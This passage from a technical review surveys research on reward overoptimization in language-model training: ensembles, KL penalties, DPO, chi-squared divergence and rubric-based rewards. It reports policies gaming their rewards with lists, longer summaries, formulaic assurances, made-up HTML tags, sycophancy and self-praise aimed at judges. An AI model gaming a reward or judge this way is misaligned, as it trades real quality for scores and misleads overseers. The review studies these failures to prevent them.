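- On Helpfulness, answers turned into lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data had that format. After training it was roughly 50%, both for the ensemble's policy and for the policies of three of its five members.
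- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A vague summary is less likely to contradict the article.

The human labels did not favour lists, which made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Several reward models still came to overrate the format, having seen few examples of it. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Disagreement among the members is a reasonable guide to uncertainty near that data, but farther away they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement can be mistaken for confidence.

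The analysis used the mean, though, so it doesn't show how the minimum would have performed. For lists, two of the five members' policies did not reach 50%. If those two reward models scored lists lower, a more cautious rule, such as the minimum, might have reduced the effect, but it could not have done much about a fault that all five shared.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

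Coste and colleagues write that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n. The title of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Differences between the ensembles can't explain the disagreement, since Coste and colleagues got the better result with the less diverse kind.

The labels are a more likely explanation. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which favours no particular feature, such as length or formatting, and so gives the reward models no common bias. Each model fits the noise differently, and an ensemble is good at averaging out these errors. Human labellers also make consistent mistakes, which can give all the models the same bias.

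The measurements differed too. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on the gold score, while Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific faults in the text, which is how they found the lists. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy for 20,000 steps at every KL weight, roughly to convergence, whereas most of the earlier PPO runs stopped at 3,000.

In both studies, an ensemble beat the average single reward model of the same size. The claim that ensembles reduce overoptimization counts as "shown in one setting" under the grades set out earlier because, although two groups found the benefit on different tasks, both relied on a model to do the judging.

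### Why shared errors do not average out

The formula for the effective number of judges also applies to reward models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses it to calculate how often an ensemble is right when each model's verdict contains normally distributed noise. Suppose each model is right 69% of the time, which is typical of the reward models described above. Five models with independent noise would be right about 87% of the time. If the correlation between their noise is 0.5, they would be right only about 74% of the time, and adding more models could not raise that above 76%.

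Even this may be optimistic for a policy in training, because the average correlation describes typical responses, while training favors unusual ones that all members overrate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a related result that, for panels of models that give discrete answers, correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often the whole panel fails together.

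In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analysed a policy that exactly solves the KL-penalised objective for the mean of n reward models. They assumed that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, such as models from repeated training runs with new seeds. They proved that as n increases, the policy's true reward approaches what it would earn by optimising the average reward model of that distribution, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The policy therefore approaches the best one possible if the average model is right, but if that model has a bias, it approaches the policy that the bias favours.

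The exact solution multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and one reward model overrates a response by a full point. Training on that model alone makes the response about 22,000 times more likely, relative to others, than it should be. If we instead train on the mean of five models and only one makes the error, the mean is 0.2 too high and the factor falls to about 7, but if all five make it, the factor is still about 22,000.

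Averaging the reward models removes the independent part of their errors even when they share a bias, though the shared bias limits how much averaging can help. The proof therefore doesn't show that ensembles help only when their errors are unbiased, as is sometimes claimed.

The guarantee is also loose when the KL weight β is low, because it contains a constant that can be as large as exp(2m/β)/β, where m is the largest possible absolute reward. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the constant can reach almost 5 billion. Real ensembles may do far better than this worst case, but a developer can't use the theorem to decide how many reward models to train. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles and refer to the two studies above for the evidence.

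### A panel of judge models

The same idea applies when language models act as judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems without showing it the answers. The reward was the log-probability that a judge would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" The researchers had the answers, so they could measure true accuracy with a simple check, without relying on another model.

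When the policy acted as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was "the only logical conclusion", and the judge accepted them.

Rentschler and Roberts then used a panel of four judges, consisting of the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. They averaged the four log-probabilities, which gives a dissenting judge more influence than averaging the probabilities would. If three judges are 99% sure an answer is correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 75%, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to 31%. The panel made the reward smoother, but the same late collapse followed. The policy had found templates that most of the judges accepted, even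 though the judges came from different developers.

Giving the judge a small share of the correct answers did work. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge could see the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, and declined only slightly with 1%. This is an easy remedy wherever a developer can obtain a few reliable answers.

The experiment is a limited test of ensembles because the published training loss has no KL term, and Rentschler and Roberts did not try using the minimum score or a variance penalty. Without a KL term, ensembles also failed to stop overoptimization completely in the PPO runs of Coste and colleagues. Still, Rentschler and Roberts's measure of accuracy is more reliable than any model's score. The broader claim that ensembles prevent reward hacking gets the grade "mixed" because it held in best-of-n with synthetic labels but failed with human labels and with this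 panel.

### Cheaper versions

A full ensemble of five reward models takes five times the memory and computation of one. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), Zhang, Ton and colleagues consider this impractical for large reward models, because every model in the ensemble must stay in memory while the policy trains.

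Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, saves memory by freezing the language model and training a small set of added weights, so five reward models can share one copy of the large model. Zhang and colleagues point out that this still takes a good deal of computation, since every response has to go through the model once for each set of added weights. The reward models also share all their pretraining, which worked less well than separate pretraining in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. To compensate, some developers add a term to the training loss that rewards differences between the reward models.

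Weight averaging takes even less compute. A method called WARM fine-tunes several reward models from the same starting point and averages their parameters into one model, which takes no more compute to run than any other single reward model. But the averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to measure, and the minimum and the variance penalty can't be used.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared several of these options in PPO runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and a KL weight of 0.01. The paper's own method copies parts of one model eight times, trains the copies as specialists and merges them back into a model of the original size. In its better configurations, it generally earned higher gold scores than WARM or four-model ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. But the merged model's gold score also declined after its peak. There is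 also reason to doubt the baselines, because the ordinary reward model picked the preferred reply only 44.6% of the time on a standard set of comparisons of helpful replies, which is worse than guessing. The result needs confirmation from another group.

Zhang and colleagues took a different route and estimated uncertainty from one reward model. Its last layer turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, e. They compute

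U = b · √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ),

where M summarises the same lists for all the responses in the reward model's training data, and b is a constant. U is small for a response that resembles the training data and large for one that does not. This addresses the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified, since an unfamiliar response gets a high value even if every member of an ensemble would have rated it highly. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, so for real models it is only a guide. Zhang and colleagues report that a training method built on U did better than standard PPO and earlier uncertainty penalties on two datasets, with human-assisted evaluation.

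### Biases that strong reward models have in common

Ensembles of stronger and more varied reward models might share fewer errors than five copies of T5. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, ICML 2026) examined five public reward models for known biases. Three came from the same training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, but used different base models. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older, weaker model based on DeBERTa.

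Some biases differed between reward models. On school mathematics problems, the DeBERTa model unfairly favoured long answers, while several newer models penalised length, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier bias. An ensemble of models with opposite biases could cancel part of the error.

All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of doubt. When the correct answer contained the admission, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average. All five favoured agreement with mistaken users, each switching to the user's wrong answer on between 23.7% and 63.3% of the questions it could otherwise get right.

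Fein and colleagues did not combine the five models or report how often the models failed on the same questions. Even if the failures were independent, the individual rates suggest that a majority vote of the five would side with the mistaken user about 38% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the best single model. The 38% is a rough estimate because each model's rate comes from a slightly different set of questions. Adding weaker models for variety can therefore make an ensemble worse than its best member.

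An alternative is to correct a known bias inside each reward model. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a model's internal activations that separates, for example, hedged answers from unhedged ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases related to length and expressed doubt, and average accuracy on a general benchmark for reward models stayed within a percentage point of the original 70.1%. The method did not work for sycophancy, because whenever it made a reward model less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were wrong, it also made the model less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right, or made the model worse in some other way.

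## The KL penalty against reward hacking

A KL penalty leaves the reward model's errors in place but limits how far the policy can exploit them. It could therefore help even with errors that every member of an ensemble shares.

A KL penalty could limit the damage from reward hacking in two ways. It might keep the policy closer to the reference model, so that it settles at 10 nats instead of drifting to 100. It might also lead training to a different policy, one that is better than an unpenalised policy at the same distance. If the penalty only limits distance, a developer who can tell when quality peaks could get the same benefit by stopping the run at that point.

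### Does the penalty steer?

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size, using PPO with several KL penalty weights, and plotted gold reward against KL divergence. A larger weight made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. They liken the penalty's effect to early stopping.

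The penalty did raise the proxy reward at the same divergence, and it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. A developer who watched only the proxy would have wrongly concluded that the penalty made training more efficient.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings. PPO also limits each update, which slowed the policy's drift even in the runs without a penalty. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

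A later experiment gives some support to the warning. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions, and stopped every run early based on its win rate. A KL penalty still improved the results, though it should have added little if it were only a form of early stopping. The 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference responses 52.8% of the time with the penalty and 44.2% without it, and the two smaller models gained about 4 and 6 percentage points. However, the researchers did not compare the runs at equal KL divergence, and they tuned the penalty weight, a setting the unpenalised runs lacked.

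The claim that a penalty gives a better result for the same movement is therefore graded "contradicted". That grade rests on one experiment by one group, and a second careful test could change it.

Reference resets can work better than a fixed penalty. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals during training. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summarisation task, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, i rounds of training with penalty weight β lead to the same optimal policy as one round with weight β/i, but no fixed weight matched the gold scores that resets achieved at the same divergence. The result therefore depended on the path of training as well as the objective. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, resets made no difference.

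### Does limiting movement limit damage?

The evidence for the KL penalty is much better. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a chat model against a small reward model and scored it with a larger one. The chat model scored 16.37 before training. Its median score over five runs was 9.16 after training without a penalty and 16.81 with the best KL weight. The gain over the starting model was small, but the penalty prevented a large loss.

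Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a small judge model that could see the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. Without a KL penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The table shows the penalty's benefit, measured by the share of test problems the policies answered correctly rather than by a model's opinion.

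| Training | 0.5B policy, judge reward | 1.5B policy, judge reward | 0.5B policy, rule-based reward | 1.5B policy, rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger policy was far less accurate when trained on the judge's reward than when trained on the rule-based reward. The penalty closed about three quarters of that gap. For the smaller policy, the penalty raised accuracy by only 3.5 points, about the same as the variation between unpenalised runs.

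Gradient regularization did better in all four columns. It penalizes the size of the training gradient, on the theory that hacks sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the policy changes the score sharply. This steers training towards flatter regions without requiring the policy to stay close to the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues point out that it could lead a policy to a flat region where the reward is wrong, although they did not see this happen.

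*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a similar pattern in human ratings, which rose for policies held close to the reference model and fell for policies that moved far from it. Based on this study and the two above, we rate the claim that a suitable KL penalty limits the damage from reward hacking as "shown in several settings".

A weak KL penalty may only delay reward hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR with a variant of GRPO. At a penalty weight of 0.001, gold reward collapsed. At 0.01, it peaked at a divergence of around 100 nats and then fell. The final policy beat the human-written summaries only 21.0% of the time, compared with 15.7% before reinforcement learning. Their own method, which gives less weight to responses whose scores are fragile, reached 60.0%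 at the same penalty weight. It also collapsed at 0.001, so it did not replace the penalty.

The reported comparison of weights stops at 0.01, so it may understate what a KL penalty can do. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the weight on the same task, with the same base model and gold reward model, and got 62.2% with ordinary GRPO. The two set-ups may differ in training length or preference data, but the contrast suggests that tuning the weight can help as much as adopting a new method.

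### DPO overoptimizes too

DPO might be expected to avoid this problem, because it has no separate reward model to exploit and its β comes from the same penalised objective. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which compare log-probabilities in the same way but use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

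Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew, much as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. With a small β, the models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Overoptimization was worst in small models. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference at the same β, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

Long summaries were an obvious possible cause of the overoptimization, since DPO is known to exaggerate a preference for length. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training loss of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but the model still overoptimized, perhaps more than before. The corrected version also did worse than the ordinary one when both were kept close to the reference model.

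They then measured how well response length predicted the reward implied by the policy, and found that length explained more of that reward when the KL budget was tight. They hypothesize that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones. A small divergence therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned the right thing, because much of the change a tight penalty allows may still go into a superficial habit.

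### How a huge reward can cost almost no divergence

These experiments concern typical reward models. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors.

Suppose one response in a thousand from the reference model earns a reward of 1,000 by mistake, while the others earn about 0. The mistaken rewards contribute 1 to the average. If the policy raises the share of such responses from 0.1% to 1%, they contribute 10. The divergence is

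0.01 · log(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats.

With β = 0.1, the policy gains 9 points of reward and incurs a KL penalty of 0.0014. Nearly all its responses are the same as before, so true quality has hardly changed.

Rarer and larger errors can raise the average by the same amount with even less divergence. If a response scored at 1,000,000 becomes more likely, going from one in a billion to one in 100,000, it also contributes 10 to the average, but the divergence is only about 0.00008 nats.

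The theorem generalises this example to any reward with a heavy tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), however small a is. Financial returns are a familiar case. The proof builds a suitable policy as follows:

1. Choose a target gain c and a high threshold t. Let p be the reference model's chance of producing a response with a reward above t.
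2. Scale up the probability of all those responses by the same factor, so that together they have probability c/t. Scale down everything else to compensate.
3. Each of these responses is worth more than t, so together they contribute more than (c/t) · t = c to the average reward.
4. The divergence is roughly (c/t) · log( (c/t)/p ). With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

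Since c has no upper limit, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the reference. If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference can be no better than it in true quality. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

With a light tail, the policy can't gain the same reward with so little divergence. If p = e^(−t), the divergence in step 4 is about c nats however high the threshold is. For instance, raising the probability of a response worth 1,000 from e^(−1000) to 1% produces a divergence of about 9.9 nats, some 700 times as much as in the first example.

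Kwa and colleagues also consider a proxy reward equal to true quality plus an independent error, where both have light tails and true quality has no upper limit. They prove that the true quality of the best penalised policy then grows without bound as β approaches zero, so even a very weak penalty is safe in this case.

They tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked light-tailed for the Pythia model and were ambiguous for Starling. On 16,000 more realistic texts from a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so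 worse errors could exist elsewhere.

The theorem also shows only that harmful policies exist, but ordinary training might never find one. A developer can remove this risk by capping the reward, although a cap distorts the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as in trading.

If reward models have light tails, the drop in quality in the experiments by Gao and colleagues needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, because the features that produce a large error also tend to make a response worse. The guarantee can fail even when errors average zero at every level of quality. If mediocre responses get much noisier scores than excellent ones, the highest scores will mostly go to mediocre responses whose errors happen to be large and positive. So the theorem does not explain the common kind of reward hacking, though it does show that a small KL divergence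 does not necessarily mean little hacking.

### Penalising a different divergence

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between policy and reference, so it is lenient when a very rare response becomes merely uncommon. Laidlaw and colleagues propose the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1:

χ² = Σ π(y | x) · ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − 1.

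In the two examples above, raising a response's probability from 0.1% to 1% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 0.08, and raising it from one in a billion to one in 100,000 gives about 0.10. The KL divergence is more than a hundred times smaller in the second example, while the chi-squared divergence is slightly larger.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for this penalty. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference model's own behaviour, and measure gains over the reference in standard deviations. Then

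true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ).

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but no true gain is guaranteed if the proxy gain is below 0.6. The formula suggests a penalty on the square root of χ², with a weight of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward. Rules for setting the weight are rare, and this one requires some trustworthy scores to estimate r.

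In the chat experiment described earlier, the best chi-squared penalty reached 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL. That difference is smaller than the spread across the KL runs (0.27), so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better for chat models. The chi-squared runs did vary less.

What the penalty compares matters more for agents that act over many steps, because small changes at each step can add up to a very different outcome. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that stayed close to the reference in each action still let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by penalising differences in the situations the policy reached rather than in its actions. The two penalties are equivalent for a single reply to a prompt.

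### When the reward is only pass or fail

A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 has no heavy tail, but a KL penalty still cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that pass the check. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor, which is exp(1/β) before normalization, where β is the weight of the penalty. If a tenth of the accepted responses were hacks before training, a tenth will be hacks afterwards, whatever the value of β.

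Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested the KL penalty on a tiny transformer that multiplied single digits, using a checker they had set to accept certain wrong answers as well as the correct ones. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training without a penalty cut that share to about 2.5%, because the model learned from all the other problems on which the checker rejected the same answer. A KL penalty with β = 0.3 undid this improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

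The penalty can also have the opposite effect. When one wrong answer passed on every problem, training without the penalty at a higher learning rate raised the share of hacks by 60 percentage points, so pulling the model back towards the original should help there. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the original model's accepted answers are correct more often than they would be after training without it. Their model had about 100,000 parameters and gave two-character answers, so this is more an explanation to test on real models than a forecast.

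### The same β can mean different things

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common ways to estimate KL divergence from samples during training. K1 is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for each sampled token. K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π. Both give the right divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less.

Problems arise when the code uses the KL estimate to update the model. It can subtract the estimate from the reward, as PPO traditionally does with K1, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does with K3. Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average.

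K1 in the loss has no effect on average. For example, in the coin-flip model from the first section, with "heads" at 90%, a small increase in that probability changes log π at a rate of 1/0.9 for heads and −1/0.1 for tails. These rates cancel when weighted by how often each outcome occurs. The code reports a penalty, but it only adds noise, however high the developer sets β.

Putting K3 in the loss does pull the policy back toward the reference model, but its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. The table shows how strongly each version pulls on the probability of heads, per unit of β.

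| Reference probability | Policy probability | K1 in the reward | K3 in the loss | K1 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 50% | 99% | 4.6 | 49.5 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 6.9 | 2.0 | 0 |

For small changes, the two working versions agree. For larger ones, k3 in the loss pulls much harder than the other version when the policy is about to drop a common response, and more weakly when a rare response has become common. Discovering a hack makes a rare response common, so a β that worked in PPO may be too small in GRPO.

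Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each combination. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and the stable ones resembled runs with no penalty. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. K3 in the loss and K1 in the reward were both stable, but K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen trained with K1 in the reward scored higher than with K3 in the loss, by a relative margin of about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. The study rewarded correct answers and measured accuracy, so it does not show which version best prevents reward hacking.

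### Why some recipes leave the penalty out

Ackermann and colleagues name two 2025 recipes that drop the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards: GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI. They say developers drop it because they want the model to move further from its starting point than a penalty would allow. The penalty also slows training and may not improve the result. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi model, kept the penalty to make training more stable.

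Experiments support both choices. In the GSM8K runs with a rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference to the larger one's. Shah and colleagues also found that a smaller β gave higher accuracy. But when they trained on responses from a policy several updates out of date, as large-scale systems often do to save time, a penalty of 0.005 stabilised runs that were unstable without it.

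Neither recipe is evidence that the KL penalty is unnecessary when the reward comes from a learned reward model or a judge. The same GSM8K experiments show that omitting the penalty in those cases can produce very bad results.

### Choosing β

If the reward doubles in scale, the KL weight β must double to have the same effect, so published values are hard to reuse even with the same estimator. The weight needed also depends on the reward model. Coste and colleagues' ensembles needed a much smaller weight than a single reward model did.

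A simple model in Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, shows why a small change in β can matter so much. The reference model nearly always gives a good response but occasionally gives a bad one, which the judge scores higher than the good one. Suppose the bad response appears once in a thousand times and the judge favours it by one point. By the exact solution, training multiplies its odds by exp(1/β):

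| β | Share of bad responses after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

Checking the judge on the reference model's responses would almost certainly miss this, because 999 in 1,000 of them are fine. Human labels are more informative on responses from a policy already trained against the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues develop a method that samples from such a policy and favours its less likely responses. In their tests on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with human labels on these samples reduced reward hacking, while using labels on the reference model's responses did not.

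A developer has to try several values of the penalty weight β. A reasonable sweep includes zero and a few weights spaced by a factor of about three, and records an independent measure of quality throughout each run. The best choice is the weight with the highest final quality among those for which quality does not fall from its peak by the end of training. Some systems instead adjust β automatically to hold the divergence near a target, which makes runs easier to compare but would not stop the rare, enormous errors described by Kwa and colleagues.

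| What to watch | Penalty too weak | Penalty too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent quality score | Falls while the proxy reward rises | Stays close to the reference model's score |
| KL divergence | Keeps growing | Levels off early at a low value |
| Reward model's accuracy on new responses | Drops towards 50% | Stays near its starting value |
| Effect of a smaller β | Quality peaks earlier or falls further | Final quality improves |

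In the unsuccessful run by Ono and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses approached chance as the divergence grew. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient grew larger as the policy began to hack the judge, which is another warning sign and requires no labels.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true quality may begin to fall before the proxy reward levels off, so a plateau is not a safe signal to stop training. The usual training statistics are no better a guide for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's win rate and either its training loss or how often its implied reward picked the preferred response. A developer using DPO should therefore save several checkpoints within the first pass through the data and compare the responses they produce.

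## Written criteria and rubrics against reward hacking

Rubrics are meant to correct the faulty score that a KL penalty leaves in place. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calls rubric-based rewards "an effective remedy" for over-optimization. *CDRRM* (2026) argues that the opaque score of a Bradley-Terry reward model makes a policy prone to reward hacking, while a rubric is transparent.

The argument for rubrics is that a learned reward model can learn to reward length or lists, while a rubric specifies what a good response needs. A response should get no points for length unless a criterion mentions it, and anyone can see which criteria it got points for. This makes faults in the reward easier to find, but the policy can still exploit them until someone does.

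### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, labelling each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. (Constitutional AI, which the next section covers, applies one fixed list of principles to every prompt.) During training, a judge model marks each criterion k as met (g = 1) or unmet (g = 0), and the reward is a weighted share of the available points:

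R = [ Σ w·g over criteria with w > 0, plus Σ |w|·(1 − g) over criteria with w < 0 ] / Σ |w|.

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and a response earns points by avoiding it. Some versions instead subtract points for faults and divide the total by the sum of the positive weights only.

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A baby that young with a fever needs to see a doctor the same day. The table scores two invented responses with an invented rubric. The long one covers causes, fluids and thermometers, and ends by suggesting a visit to the doctor if the fever lasts three days. The short one tells the parent in two sentences to take the baby to a doctor today.

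| Criterion | Weight | Long response | Short response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises contacting a doctor | 5 | Met | Met |
| States what temperature counts as a fever | 3 | Met | Unmet |
| Names common causes | 2 | Met | Unmet |
| Advises giving fluids | 2 | Met | Unmet |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin | −3 | Avoided | Avoided |
| Reward | | 16/16 = 1.00 | 9/16 = 0.56 |

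The long response is dangerous but gets full marks. If GRPO sampled both responses, it would make the long one more likely and the short one less likely.

The judge applied the rubric correctly here, but the rubric left out urgency, so a better judge would not have helped. A judge can also misapply a sound rubric, for example by crediting a response for "advises contacting a doctor" when it only says to watch for warning signs. Fixing that error requires a better judge, and rewriting the rubric may not help.

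### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, not used in training, checked the results. On the original model's responses, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

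Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria the panel considered unmet. This share rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

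The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit and sorted the explanations. In 36% of cases, the judge had given credit when the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35% it had credited something the response never stated, and in 29% it had accepted a related idea or the right general topic as enough. These proportions were nearly the same for both judges, though the weak one made about seven times as many errors. Splitting compound criteria into single ones would therefore address only about a third of the errors.

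On labels from medical experts, the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.2 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Since these scores are so close, the panel may be wrong when it rejects a credit from gpt-oss-120b. The rise in the weak-judge runs is stronger evidence than the strong judge's figures, because a constant error rate in the panel would not produce it.

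### Which judge biases a policy finds

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they plant one bias at a time. The reward is

rubric score + 0.5 · b,

where b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the response and 0 if it does not. The policy trains on the sum, and the researchers log the rubric score separately. They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B in both judging roles, on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. The table shows the step at which the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses.

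| Planted bias | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings and warm closing phrases | Not exploited | 68 |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A rigid three-part format | 301 | Not exploited |

The policy exploited a bias sooner when the favored feature was already more common in successful responses relative to unsuccessful ones. In the first 60 steps, warm phrases on HealthBench were about equally common in both, and the policy exploited them early. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy took several hundred steps to find it. The same ordering held within each dataset, though each had only three cases. The researchers suspect that the two unexploited biases involve features the policy rarely produced, and that longer training might have uncovered them.

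Hacks spread faster after discovery when the model could produce them more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the rigid format 66% of the time and each of the other three features at least 95% of the time. The rigid format was also the slowest hack to spread.

On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. Such damage might not show up on a general benchmark. In the instruction-following runs, the policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, higher than the 8.5 for the policy trained without it.

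### When the rubric leaves something out

To test whether a good judge is enough, Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare responses from the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

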